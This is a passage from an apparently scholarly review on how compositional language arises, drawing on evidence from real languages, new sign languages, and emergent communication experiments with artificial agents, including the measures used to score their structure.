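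Comparisons between experimental conditions are better evidence for how people change a language than for how the first people acquired one. They can show that new learners, misunderstandings or a larger set of meanings make a difference among modern speakers, but not that the same conditions would have been enough to produce a language before anyone had one. Testing that would require a group of adults who have never used a language, which no laboratory can recruit.

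## What real languages reveal about environment and community

People speak thousands of languages in very different places and communities, and a few are young enough that researchers have watched them develop. If the demands of the environment shaped human language, these languages might still show traces of it.

### Words for snow and ice

The best-known claim about language and environment is that Eskimo languages have many words for snow. Popular accounts exaggerated the number so much that many linguists now avoid the subject. In *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016) tested a less famous claim by the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who linked the use of one word for both snow and ice to warm climates, where people have less need to tell the two apart.

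The researchers searched dictionaries and grammars in a university library, looking for one language from each of 94 groups. They found 50 with words for both snow and ice. A second, larger set came from online word lists. They left out languages that lacked one or both words, because finding that people who never see snow have no word for it would be trivial. They looked up the average temperature where each language is spoken.

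| | Library survey | Online word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with one word for both | 13 | 21 |
| Languages with separate words | 37 | 145 |
| Estimated chance of one word at 8.7°C (English) | 9% | 3% |
| Estimated chance of one word at 21.8°C (Nahuatl, in Mexico) | 31% | 26% |

These estimates account for related languages resembling each other, and the link with temperature remained when the researchers also accounted for region. Languages with a single word occurred only in warm places, while those with separate words occurred everywhere, in some cases because speakers had borrowed a word from a colonial language.

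Regier and colleagues also found that people mentioned snow and ice less often in warmer places, both in Twitter messages in 18 languages and in English ones from 25 American urban areas. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had suggested that Arctic hunters might take snow for granted, much as people who spend their time on beaches have only one word for sand. The messages date from 2009 to 2013, so they are only a rough guide to what people needed to discuss when these words developed.

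Another possibility was that languages in warm places make fewer distinctions of every kind, so the researchers examined 899 pairs of meanings that some languages express with one word. Only two pairs had a more significant positive link with temperature than snow and ice did.

Ancestry can still override such effects. Languages at high altitudes often use one word for fog and cloud, but Urban (2023), in *Foggy connections, cloudy frontiers*, found that language families differ in this tendency. *The adaptive value of languages*, an editorial that summarises the work, notes that the pattern did not hold within the Quechuan family, whose speakers live at both low and high altitudes.

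Even a firm result about snow would reveal little about grammar. A community can start or stop distinguishing snow from ice by adding or dropping one word, without changing how it builds sentences. A holistic code could also have either one signal for both or a separate signal for each. Like Perfors and Navarro's experiment with squares, the study is evidence about how words divide up meanings, not about how people combine words.

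### A new language in Nicaragua

Sign languages can begin whenever deaf people form a community, so researchers can use them to study how grammar begins. They can't do this with spoken languages, because all of those are thousands of years old or descend from languages that are.

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Many communicated with their families through home signs, systems they built from common gestures, but they had no shared sign language. In 1977 an expanded school for special education opened in Managua with about 50 deaf pupils, and within a few years there were more than 200. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the children began to develop signs among themselves, and each new group learned from the pupils already there.

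In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) compared ten signers from each of three cohorts, all of whom had started signing by the age of six. The signers watched a cartoon and retold the story to a peer. Ten hearing people told it in Spanish, and the team analysed only their gestures. The researchers focused on events such as rolling down a hill, which have a manner (rolling) and a path (down). A single hand movement can show both at once, whereas English uses a word for each.

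| Group | Showed manner and path in one movement | Showed them one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

The rows can add up to more than 100 per cent because some expressions did both.

Separating the signs creates an ambiguity, since *roll* followed by *descend* could mean that the cat rolled and then descended. Some signers avoided this by repeating the first sign, as in *roll descend roll*. They used the same pattern to link other things, as in *climb pipe climb*. The hearing speakers never used this pattern in their gestures.

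The first cohort kept signing in the older way as adults, although younger signers had developed a different way. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children break events into parts and recombine them more readily than adolescents and adults do. This supports the idea that new learners give a language structure. But Senghas and colleagues attribute the structure to how children learn, and reject the view that it comes from cultural transmission alone.

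The environment is a poor explanation for the difference between the cohorts, because actions such as rolling and climbing were no more complicated in 1984 than before. It also can't explain why the language began when it did. Earlier generations of deaf Nicaraguans had lived in a complex world too, but they had no community of signers. A complex environment was therefore not enough to produce a shared language.

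*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* divides the creation of a new sign language into improvisation, interaction between signers and transmission to new learners. In Managua, interaction and transmission began within a few years of each other, while the number of signers was also growing, so it is hard to tell their effects apart.

Some of the structure seems to come from improvisation. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, 2024) compared four adults who still used only home signs with four signers from each of the first two LSN cohorts. The participants described scenes such as someone putting several pens on a table. All three groups used the shape or direction of the hand to show whether somebody was acting, and repeated a movement to show that there were several objects. The second cohort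 was more likely to spread this information over two or more verbs. One person can therefore develop some reusable parts without a community of signers or a chain of learners, although the home signers did communicate with hearing relatives and friends.

It is also debatable how far the later cohorts had moved towards a grammar. Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, argues that separating manner from path is only a first step, because signers must also combine them according to consistent rules. Established sign languages usually express both in a single movement with distinct meaningful components. Getz expects Nicaraguan signers to return to single movements of this more structured kind, and sees a possible start in the third cohort. But the difference between the second and third cohorts is small, and each had only ten signers.

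Nicaraguan signers also started with gestures that resembled their meanings more closely than the random strings in Kirby's simulations did. A gesture for rolling down a hill looks like the event, so people can probably understand a gesture for rolling up one the first time they see it. Learners in the simulations had no such help. The signers' language is therefore not a direct example of arbitrary whole words breaking up into parts.

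### A village where some structure came late

Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language began about 90 years ago in a family with four deaf siblings, according to *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*. The village, in Israel, has about 4,000 people, about 150 of them deaf, and many hearing villagers also sign. Complex structure developed more slowly than the linguists who studied the language expected. They had thought it would develop very quickly because children there could learn from adult signers.

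*The gradual emergence of phonological form in a new language* (Sandler, Aronoff and colleagues, 2011) found that the Al-Sayyid villagers had a full language but had not yet developed a system of meaningless parts. In English, *cat* and *hat* differ by one sound, which has no meaning of its own. In Israeli Sign Language, the signs for "send" and "scold" have the same handshape and movement, but signers make one near the body and the other near the face. Kirby and Tamariz call this structure combinatoriality, to distinguish it from compositionality. Al-Sayyid signers do combine meaningful signs into sentences.

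The linguist Charles Hockett argued in 1960 that languages need meaningless parts only once they have so many words that whole signals become hard to tell apart. Plotkin and Nowak's limit on the number of distinguishable sounds rests on the same reasoning. Sandler and colleagues think Al-Sayyid supports Hockett's view that meaningless parts can come late. Signs can resemble what they mean, and people may be able to distinguish more of them than unanalysed sounds. But the researchers doubt that vocabulary size is the only cause. They found early traces of meaningless parts among children and in one family with many deaf members, and suggest that these parts develop partly as signs become conventional and automatic.

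The community may matter as well. Israeli Sign Language is about as young as Al-Sayyid's sign language but already has this structure. Most of Israel's deaf community, about 10,000 people from varied backgrounds, uses it, while the deaf signers of Al-Sayyid belong to one close-knit village. People who know each other well may manage with less uniform signs. But the two languages also have different histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of community size.

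It isn't clear whether other new languages would develop in the same order. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* followed a child home signer, Julio, who seemed to develop the meaningless kind of structure relatively early and some meaningful contrasts later. The researchers point out that the studies may have looked at different parts of grammar.

Some features of young languages may also exist because their early signers started learning language late. According to *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language*, signers in Nicaragua and second-generation signers in Al-Sayyid tended to mention only one person or animal per verb, so they would describe a man pushing a woman in two clauses. People who learned American Sign Language late, as their first language, have the same tendency, although that language is well established.

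### Communities of strangers

Languages differ greatly in how many people speak them. In *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure*, Lupyan and Dale (2010) proposed the linguistic niche hypothesis, which holds that languages adapt to their communities. Languages with many speakers are more likely to have adult learners, who struggle with complicated word endings and so fail to pass them on. In small communities, nearly everyone learns the language as a child, and the extra information in the endings may even help children learn.

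Speakers of Yagua, in Peru, choose among five past-tense endings according to how long ago something happened. English speakers can add "a few hours ago" or leave it out. Lupyan and Dale compared the grammar of 2,236 languages with their number of speakers, the area they covered and the number of neighbouring languages. These measures, especially the number of speakers, were significantly related to 26 of 28 grammatical features, and for 23 features the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for language family. Languages with more speakers generally had simpler word endings and relied more on separate words.

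A language can have simpler endings without being more compositional, because a regular past-tense ending is as much a reusable part as "ago" is. *Linguistic correlates of societal variation* makes the more relevant claim that open societies seem to favour greater compositionality and more transparent meanings, while close-knit ones have more idioms and irregular forms.

Such claims are hard to test mainly because languages aren't independent cases. Suppose the speakers of one language with few endings spread across a continent, and their language split into twenty large ones. All twenty would probably have few endings, but they would count as one piece of evidence, not twenty. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other.

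Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, addressed this by accounting for how 1,291 languages were related and how far apart they were. They measured how much each language relied on endings and similar attached markers, and how much information its grammar required speakers to express. Neither measure was lower in larger communities or in those with more non-native speakers. The few relationships were weak or moderate and went in the opposite direction. Ancestry accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the first measure and 68 per cent in the second.

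Shcherbakova and colleagues reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's scores and found only an extremely weak negative relationship with the number of speakers. The relationship disappeared when they left out languages with data on less than 35 per cent of the features. The original scores had included languages with data on as few as three.

Later studies have mostly supported the sceptics. Koplenig (2024), in *Still No Evidence for an Effect of the Proportion of Non-Native Speakers*, used grammatical data and texts in more than 1,100 languages and found no effect of large numbers of non-native speakers. Critics had objected to an earlier version of the study because it only divided languages by whether people commonly learn them as a second language. *Assessing the Role of Socio-Demographic Triggers on Kolmogorov-Based Complexity in Spoken English* compared varieties of English and also found that most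 social factors had no significant effect, although greater population density went with lower complexity.

Bromham, Yaxley and colleagues (2025), in *Macroevolutionary analysis of polysynthesis*, revived the argument that isolation influences language structure. They found that polysynthetic languages, in which one long word can express what takes a phrase in English, were more common in small populations with few neighbouring languages. Within months, Koplenig and Wolfer (2025), in *Statistical errors undermine claims about the evolution of polysynthetic languages*, reported mistakes in the analysis. When they accounted for language family and region, the effects disappeared or reversed.

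Such corrections can also hide a real effect. If isolation made the grammar of a whole family more complex thousands of years ago, an analysis that mainly compares languages within families will attribute the complexity to ancestry. A language's current number of speakers may also be a poor guide to the size of the community in which its grammar developed. Lupyan and Raviv (2024) warn in *A cautionary note on sociodemographic predictors of linguistic complexity* that different measures and analyses lead to different conclusions. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of community size, but it now looks doubtful that large communities generally simplify grammar.

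Contact between communities seems to have a clearer effect on how much languages differ. *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity* (Graff, Ringen and colleagues, 2026) used the genes of 5,737 people as a record of past isolation and migration, and compared them with data on up to 4,257 languages. Regions with a history of isolation had more varied language structures, even after the researchers controlled for climate, terrain, ancestry and population density. But this finding is only about variety, and languages are compositional whether or not they come from isolated regions.

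### The missing comparison group

That last fact is the central difficulty in testing the historical argument. Let p₁ be the probability that a community in a complex environment develops a compositional language, and p₀ the probability for an otherwise similar community in a simple environment. The effect of the environment is

p₁ − p₀.

Every known human community has a compositional language and lives in a complex environment. The probability that a community in a complex environment develops such a language, p₁, therefore appears to be close to 1, at least for communities that have had enough time. Nobody can estimate p₀, the same probability for a simple environment, because there are no communities in simple environments to observe. The world's languages would look the same whether p₀ were also 1, in which case environmental complexity would make no difference, or 0, in which case no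 community could develop a compositional language without it.

Small or isolated communities don't show how language would develop in a simpler world. The people of Al-Sayyid have relatives, plans, quarrels and memories to discuss, as people do in a city. Other animals may have less to communicate about, but they also differ from us in how they learn and in what they understand of each other's intentions. Sandler, Aronoff and colleagues, in *Language emergence*, refer to a "forbidden experiment", which traditionally means raising children without language to see what they would develop. That experiment would show how the environment affects language only if the experimenter also deprived some of the children of a normal world.

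Divers' hand signals, a code for a narrow purpose, have not grown into a language, which is what the argument would predict. But divers already have a language for everything else, and they can use it to agree on new signals before a dive.

Researchers can still use indirect evidence to test individual steps in the argument, such as whether what people need to discuss affects which distinctions their words make. Young sign languages could test more directly whether it also affects grammar, if researchers recorded how the range of topics grew as well as how the grammar changed. The environmental explanation would gain support if structure developed first where signers most often had something new to describe. Senghas and colleagues recorded each cohort describing the same cartoon, which shows differences in grammar but not in what the signers needed to talk about every day.

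## What it means for an invented language to generalise

Researchers can make the world of artificial agents as simple as they like, but they need a way to judge the languages the agents invent. This is hard because a language that works in one kind of new situation can fail completely in another.

### Four kinds of new situation

Suppose a sender and a receiver have trained with red circles, red squares and blue squares. In each round, the receiver picks the sender's target from two objects. After training, we could change the game in four ways.

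| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The combination | The target is a blue circle, which neither agent has met |
| The difficulty | The receiver must find the target among a thousand objects or in a cluttered picture |
| The partner | A receiver that has never played with this sender must understand its messages |
| The task | The receiver must use the messages for something else, such as sorting objects by shape |

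Suppose instead that the sender names only the colour. It can still describe the blue circle as well as any other object, by using its word for blue. If the distractor is equally likely to be any of the other three objects, the receiver is right five times out of six, because it has to guess only when the distractor is also blue. If the receiver has to choose among all four objects, it is right only half the time. So the language generalises to the new combination but not to the larger set of choices, and it is useless for sorting objects by shape.

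Communication can suffer when a sender is paired with a new receiver, even if the messages contain everything the receiver needs. The first receiver may have adapted over thousands of rounds to a complicated code that is hard for another receiver to learn. Since no receiver can interpret an unfamiliar code immediately, researchers usually train the new one on some of the sender's messages, then measure how quickly it learns and how well it interprets the rest.

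Each kind of test can also vary in difficulty. In *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023), the easiest test gives agents new problems with familiar combinations of rules. A harder test combines the rules in new ways, and an even harder one applies a rule to an attribute it was never paired with in training. The researchers also measure how well new listeners learn the language while performing a different task. A low score could be due to the new listener, the new task or both.

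### How to score a language's structure

According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the simplest way to look for compositionality is to test agents on new combinations, such as a blue square. This test assumes that agents could pass only if their language were compositional. To check that assumption, researchers need to measure the language's structure separately from the agents' success.

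The usual measure is topographic similarity, the extent to which similar objects have similar messages. It is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of attributes that differ and the number of edits needed to turn one message into the other. Each edit replaces, inserts or deletes one symbol. The correlation is usually calculated from ranks.

In one possible language, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. A second language uses the same four messages but assigns them to these objects in the order *aa*, *bb*, *ab*, *ba*.

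| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edits in the first language | Edits in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first language, the two counts always match, so their correlation is 1. In the second, both counts average 4/3. The products of each pair's two deviations from this average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations add up to 4/3 for either count, so the correlation is (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5. Using ranks gives the same answer because each count takes only two values.

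Chaabouni and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which checks whether each position in a message is about a single attribute. For a message of L symbols, it is

(1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here I(sⱼ; a₁) measures how much the symbol in position j reduces uncertainty about a₁, the attribute it gives the most information about. I(sⱼ; a₂) measures the same for a₂, the attribute it gives the second most information about. H(sⱼ) measures how much the symbol in that position varies.

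The table adds two more languages, both of which a person would call compositional. In one, the letters *r*, *b*, *c* and *s* stand for red, blue, circle and square, but "red" comes before the shape and "blue" after it. The other is the first language with a synonym, *c*, which means "red" when the object is a square.

| Language | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
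|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, then shape | aa | ab | ba | bb | 1 | 1 |
| Messages swapped | aa | bb | ab | ba | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word order varies | rc | rs | cb | sb | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Two words for red | aa | cb | ba | bb | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The swapped language scores 0.5 for positional disentanglement because its first letter still gives the shape, but its second letter gives no information about colour unless one also knows the first. The swapped language still scores higher than the language with varying word order, in which every letter has one fixed meaning. Topographic similarity more sensibly ranks the language with varying word order higher, but still takes half a point off its score because moving a letter counts as two edits.

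Real languages have synonyms and often some freedom of word order, so a low score doesn't show that a language lacks meaningful parts. A perfectly regular language can also score below 1. One of Chaabouni and colleagues' miniature examples, which used two symbols for one attribute and one for the other, scored 1 for positional disentanglement but only 0.82 for topographic similarity. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) deals with this by dividing a language's topographic similarity by the score of a perfect code for the same objects.

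### New combinations without compositional messages

Chaabouni and colleagues compared such scores with success on new combinations. Pairs of agents played a reconstruction game in worlds of 25 to 10,000 possible objects. The agents were recurrent networks, which handle a message one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. The researchers usually ran each setting ten times with different random starting weights, and tested only pairs that had learned more than 99.9 per cent of the training objects.

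When objects had two attributes with ten values each, the agents learned the training objects but could not communicate any of the new combinations. Smaller networks, which should have been less able to memorise, did no better. With 100 values per attribute, the agents got nearly all the new combinations right. Across all the worlds, the correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new combinations was 0.86.

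In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, it made no significant difference whether a world was large because its objects had many attributes or because each attribute had many values. This mattered a great deal in Brighton's model of iterated learning, but his learners heard only a few examples, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on nine tenths of all possible objects.

Larger worlds therefore also gave the agents more examples to train on. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their variety, the researchers drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute. A given colour appeared in training with about 90 shapes in the smallest world and about 45 in the largest. Although the number of examples stayed the same, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7 per cent to 66.7 and then to 22.8 as the worlds grew.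 This suggests that agents need to see each value in many combinations before they treat it as separate from the rest of the object. But the agents had only 100 symbols, so in the two larger worlds they could no longer give each value its own symbol in a single position, which may explain part of the drop.

None of this depended on the languages being compositional. The researchers looked for a correlation between structure and accuracy in 141 settings and found a significant one in only four. In the world with 100 values per attribute, languages that conveyed more than 98 per cent of new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72.

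One successful language, which used three symbols to describe two attributes, shows how this is possible. The researchers scrambled some of the symbols and checked what the receiver could still identify. It identified one attribute 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute 68 per cent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy to 100 per cent. It resolved ambiguities, much as context tells an English speaker which kind of bank someone means.

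In another equally successful language, no single symbol let the receiver identify either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time. The agents had clearly learned some system, since memorised messages would not have worked for new objects.

Of the languages that scored above 0.5 for positional disentanglement, 90 per cent conveyed more than four fifths of new combinations, compared with only 11 per cent of those that scored above 0.5 for topographic similarity. A language in which each position mostly encoded a single attribute was therefore very likely to extend to new combinations, but giving similar objects similar messages did not make this likely.

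#### New receivers

Chaabouni and colleagues then took senders whose languages had conveyed at least 80 per cent of new combinations to their original partners. They stopped training these senders and trained new receivers from scratch. Some new receivers were like the old ones, some had a tenth as many units, and some were a simpler type of network that takes in the whole message at once.

| New receiver | Correlation of positional disentanglement with learning speed | Correlation with accuracy on new combinations |
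|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Smaller | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Simpler type | 0.35 | 0.50 |

All these languages had already passed the test of new combinations, but the more compositional ones were easier for a new partner to learn. The need to describe new objects may therefore not be enough to make a language compositional, although the argument from human language assumes it is. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that compositionality may arise by chance and then last because it makes a language easier to pass on.

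### When the task changes

Chaabouni and colleagues did not choose the languages their agents developed. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote the languages themselves and trained only the receiver. Each object had two attributes, each with 31 possible values, which we can treat as numbers.

In the compositional language, the sender transmits both numbers, so an object with values 7 and 3 is "7, 3". In the entangled language, it transmits their difference and their sum, so the same object is "4, 10". If a result falls outside the range of 31 values, it wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The receiver can't work out either attribute from one symbol alone, but the two symbols together identify the object.

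The researchers gave receivers three tasks: reporting the original values, reporting their difference and sum, and calculating two other combinations of the values, which neither language supplied directly. The table shows how often an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, answered correctly for objects that were not in its training data.

| Task | Compositional language | Entangled language |
|---|---|---|
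| Report the original values | 97% | 8% |
| Report their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Calculate other combinations | 0% | 0% |

Learning time followed the same pattern. To report the original values, the receiver needed about 5 passes through the training data with the compositional language and 20 with the entangled one. When it had to report the difference and sum, these numbers were reversed.

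A language can work almost perfectly for one task and be nearly useless for another, even though its messages contain the same information. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers may be emphasising compositionality because of a human-centred bias, and should aim directly for languages that are easy to learn, pass on and extend.

But the entangled language is also compositional if the receiver needs to know the difference and the sum, because each symbol then stands for one of them. The experiment therefore shows only that the parts of a language have to match the parts of the task, not that parts don't matter. In practice, people rarely need the difference between a colour and a shape. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, make this point by noting that a language is more likely to have a word for water than one for water on a windy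 day, because water matters in many more situations.

### When one part is rare

Auersperger and Pecina also argue that Chaabouni and colleagues' test was too easy to show the benefits of compositionality. If the researchers hold back a random tenth of all combinations from training, the agents have still seen each colour with about 90 of the 100 shapes. People, by contrast, can often use a new word after hearing it once or twice.

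They therefore repeated the game with 100 values for each of two attributes, but included the value 0 in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agents then had to communicate the other 196 objects that contained a 0. Half the pairs of agents were the same kind of network as before, and the other half had a modified attention mechanism that had helped networks extend rules to new cases in other research.

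| Networks | Ordinary new combinations | New combinations with the rare value | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Modified | 98% | 42% | 0.83 |

The original networks failed, although they did well on ordinary new combinations. The modified networks' results varied widely across the 20 runs, which the average does not show. Most pairs had an accuracy close to 100 per cent, just below 50 or close to 0, depending on whether they communicated the rare value in both positions, only one or neither.

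No pair of agents generalised with a language that scored low on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, but several pairs with high-scoring languages failed to generalise. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, which is almost the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the changes to the networks could have caused both the structure and the success. When trained on a perfectly regular, hand-written language, the original receivers interpreted the rare value correctly only 44 per cent of the time, while the modified ones always did. The original networks would therefore probably have done poorly with any language. To show that compositionality is necessary, one would have to give the modified networks a language without it and see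 them fail.

The two results are compatible if the need for compositional messages depends on how much evidence agents have about each part. With 90 examples of a colour, a network can learn how the colour affects the message even if the effect is complicated, but with two or three it can do so only if the effect is simple. The original argument about human language concerned the second situation, since learners hear most words in very few of their possible combinations.

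### When the receiver learns too well

In *Emergent Communication* (2022), Rita, Pietquin and colleagues offer another explanation of why compositionality and success had seemed unrelated. They split the quantity that training tries to minimise in a reconstruction game into two parts:

H(X | M) + E[D(p ‖ r)].

The first part, the information loss, measures how uncertain someone who knows the sender's code perfectly would still be about the object X after seeing the message M. It is zero if every message refers to only one object. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, compares two distributions for each message: p, the probabilities of the objects the sender could mean, and r, the probabilities the receiver assigns to them. D is the penalty for using r when p is correct, and E averages this penalty over messages.

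Suppose the sender uses one message for red circles and red squares, which are equally common. Even a perfect receiver would have to guess between them, so the information loss for this message is one bit. If the actual receiver is 90 per cent sure that the message means a red circle, the co-adaptation loss adds about 0.74 bits. The sender can reduce the information loss by using a separate message for each shape. The co-adaptation loss can be reduced if the receiver learns the sender's habits or the sender chooses messages that the receiver finds easy to interpret.

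Rita and colleagues used objects with six attributes of ten values each, giving a million possible objects, and trained the agents on only 4,000 of them. The agents' messages soon became unambiguous, even for objects outside the training set. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones. The sender had a distinct message for each new object, but the receiver couldn't interpret it. The receiver had overfitted, adapting so closely to the training messages that it did worse on others.

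An overfitted receiver also affects the language, because it puts no pressure on the sender to make its messages easier to learn. The researchers prevented this by training a new receiver after every change to the sender, stopping either when its performance on a separate set of objects no longer improved or after a fixed number of steps. Fewer than about 50 steps was not enough training, and after more than about 250 the receiver began to overfit. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting that don't require a new receiver.

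| How the receiver trained | Attributes of new objects understood | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, as usual | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best standard remedy | 87% | 0.30 |
| Afresh each time, stopping early | 95% | 0.39 |
| Afresh each time, best number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

Topographic similarity and success on new objects rose and fell together as the number of steps varied. With the usual training, both stayed within a narrow range, which makes a correlation hard to detect and could explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found none.

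Rita and colleagues measured success by training another receiver on the finished language and stopping before it could overfit. Their scores therefore reflect both new combinations and a new partner. Chaabouni and colleagues had already found that compositional languages helped new partners, so this difference in method may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

The better training helped with photographs too. When agents trained on 1 per cent of a collection of celebrity portraits, stopping the receiver's training early raised their success on other portraits from 39 to 69 per cent. But these gains did not come with higher topographic similarity. It is unclear whether the languages lacked structure or the measure missed it, because photographs have no agreed list of attributes to compare.

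### Which measures to use

In their 2026 survey of 35 main studies, Bailey and colleagues found that 26 tested generalisation and 26 reported topographic similarity. They recommend that researchers standardise on these two measures, largely because most alternatives only work if they already know which attributes the agents are talking about. Topographic similarity can also be calculated from distances between images, or between the agents' internal representations of them. Bailey and colleagues consider the internal representations more promising, since an agent may come to group images quite differently from a separate vision system.

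They also want variants that tolerate synonyms and free word order, for example by comparing which symbols two messages contain, regardless of order. This would raise the score of the language with varying word order from 0.5 to 1. But it would also treat *ab* and *ba* as identical, although in the first language one means a red square and the other a blue circle. Researchers would therefore need several variants, and could be tempted to report the one with the highest score.

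Other papers report additional measures. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) scores synonyms, ambiguous symbols and freedom of word order separately. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) tried such scores and found them too narrow when there are far more possible messages than things to describe. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) looks directly for recurring pieces of messages with a stable meaning. The pieces it found tended to stand for a single attribute, as expected in a compositional language, but there was no obvious correlation with topographic similarity.

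All these measures work best when the meaning of a message is a list of attributes, as with "red circle", which describes something that is both red and a circle. "Good cook" doesn't work this way, because it doesn't mean someone who is both a good person and a cook. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested seven measures on nine languages they had designed, some of which used negation or let the meaning of a symbol depend on context. By most measures, the more complicated languages were not compositional. The exception was tree reconstruction error, which measures how well one can rebuild each message by combining its parts according to a learned rule.

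To use that measure, the researcher needs to know the parts and the order in which to combine them. The result also depends on which rules the researcher allows, since without limits any language would count as compositional. In Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled language, for example, each message follows from the two attributes by a simple rule of arithmetic, so a receiver that could do the arithmetic would have understood every new combination.

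## Giving artificial agents a larger and less predictable world

An experimenter can make a world large relative to the agents' language by adding things to talk about or by removing symbols. Removing symbols is easier, and researchers tried it early.

### Fewer symbols than meanings

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about an object that only the second could see. The object had a shape, a style and a colour, each with four possible values, which made 64 objects in all. Each question and answer was a single symbol.

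Bailey and colleagues describe an answering agent that, with 64 symbols, memorised the training objects and usually failed on new combinations. With only 12 symbols, one for each shape, style and colour, it still didn't name the attributes one by one, but gave the same symbol different meanings depending on what it had already said. The agents developed symbols with fixed meanings and described most new combinations correctly only when the researchers also erased the answering agent's memory after each exchange.

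Memory mattered because two answers, each chosen from 12 symbols, can form 144 sequences, enough to give each of the 64 objects its own name. An agent that remembers its first answer can treat the two answers as a single name. Without that memory, each answer has to make sense by itself.

Resnick and colleagues (2020) instead limited the length of the messages, which were strings of binary digits. Such a limit can be too tight for a compositional language. Suppose objects come in five colours and five shapes. Five binary digits form 32 strings, enough for a holistic language in which each of the 25 objects has its own string. But a compositional code with separate digits for colour and shape needs three digits for each, or six in total.

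Resnick and colleagues also expected that very large networks would memorise every object and so never develop a compositional language. They found that some networks were too small to develop such a language, but did not find that any were too large. This counts against the proposal by Galke and colleagues to give agents too little capacity to memorise. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a system is sometimes easier for networks to learn than a list is to memorise, even when they have enough capacity to memorise the list.

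Denamganaï and Walker (2020) found that longer messages helped compositionality, while more symbols generally harmed it. This may explain why two attempts to make agents communicate more economically had conflicting results. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) rewarded agents for reusing popular symbols, and their languages became more compositional. Luna and colleagues (2020) discouraged long messages as well, and their agents became worse at describing new combinations.

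Bailey and colleagues conclude from such results that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is "clearly necessary" for compositionality. Agents with a separate symbol for every meaning could still combine symbols, but would have no reason to.

A small vocabulary is not sufficient, however, because agents can also use sequences of symbols as whole names. Take four colours, four shapes and messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of four. There are 16 objects and 16 messages, so the number of ways to give every object its own message is

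16! ≈ 21 trillion.

In a compositional language of the simplest kind, one position gives the colour and the other gives the shape. There are two ways to assign the positions and 4! ways to assign the symbols in each, so the number of such languages is

2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152.

Only about one in 18 billion of the codes that would work perfectly is compositional in this sense. The small vocabulary forces agents to use more than one symbol per message, but it doesn't favour the 1,152 compositional codes over the rest, so that preference has to come from something in the learners or the game.

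The simplest world in *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) had 100,000 objects with five attributes, and the agents had 50 symbols, exactly one for each attribute value. Agents that trained directly on identifying target objects in this world got only 25 per cent right, and few of their symbols had a consistent meaning. Other agents had the same vocabulary but first practised on an easier game. They identified every target and used one symbol for each attribute value.

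### Describing what objects have in common

In the practice game, the sender saw several targets that shared a single feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square. The sender needed a symbol for "blue", because one for "circle" would not have covered both.

Mu and Goodman (2021) had introduced games of this kind. In one version, the sender described a set of objects with a common property, and the receiver had to find them among distractors. In another, the two agents saw different examples of the same concept, such as red triangles of different sizes and positions. Bailey and colleagues report that describing sets produced higher topographic similarity than describing single objects, and that showing the agents different examples raised it further. A sender with one picture can identify it by an accidental property such as brightness, as agents probably did in the experiment with blobs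 of noise. Such properties are less useful when the targets differ in everything except their colour.

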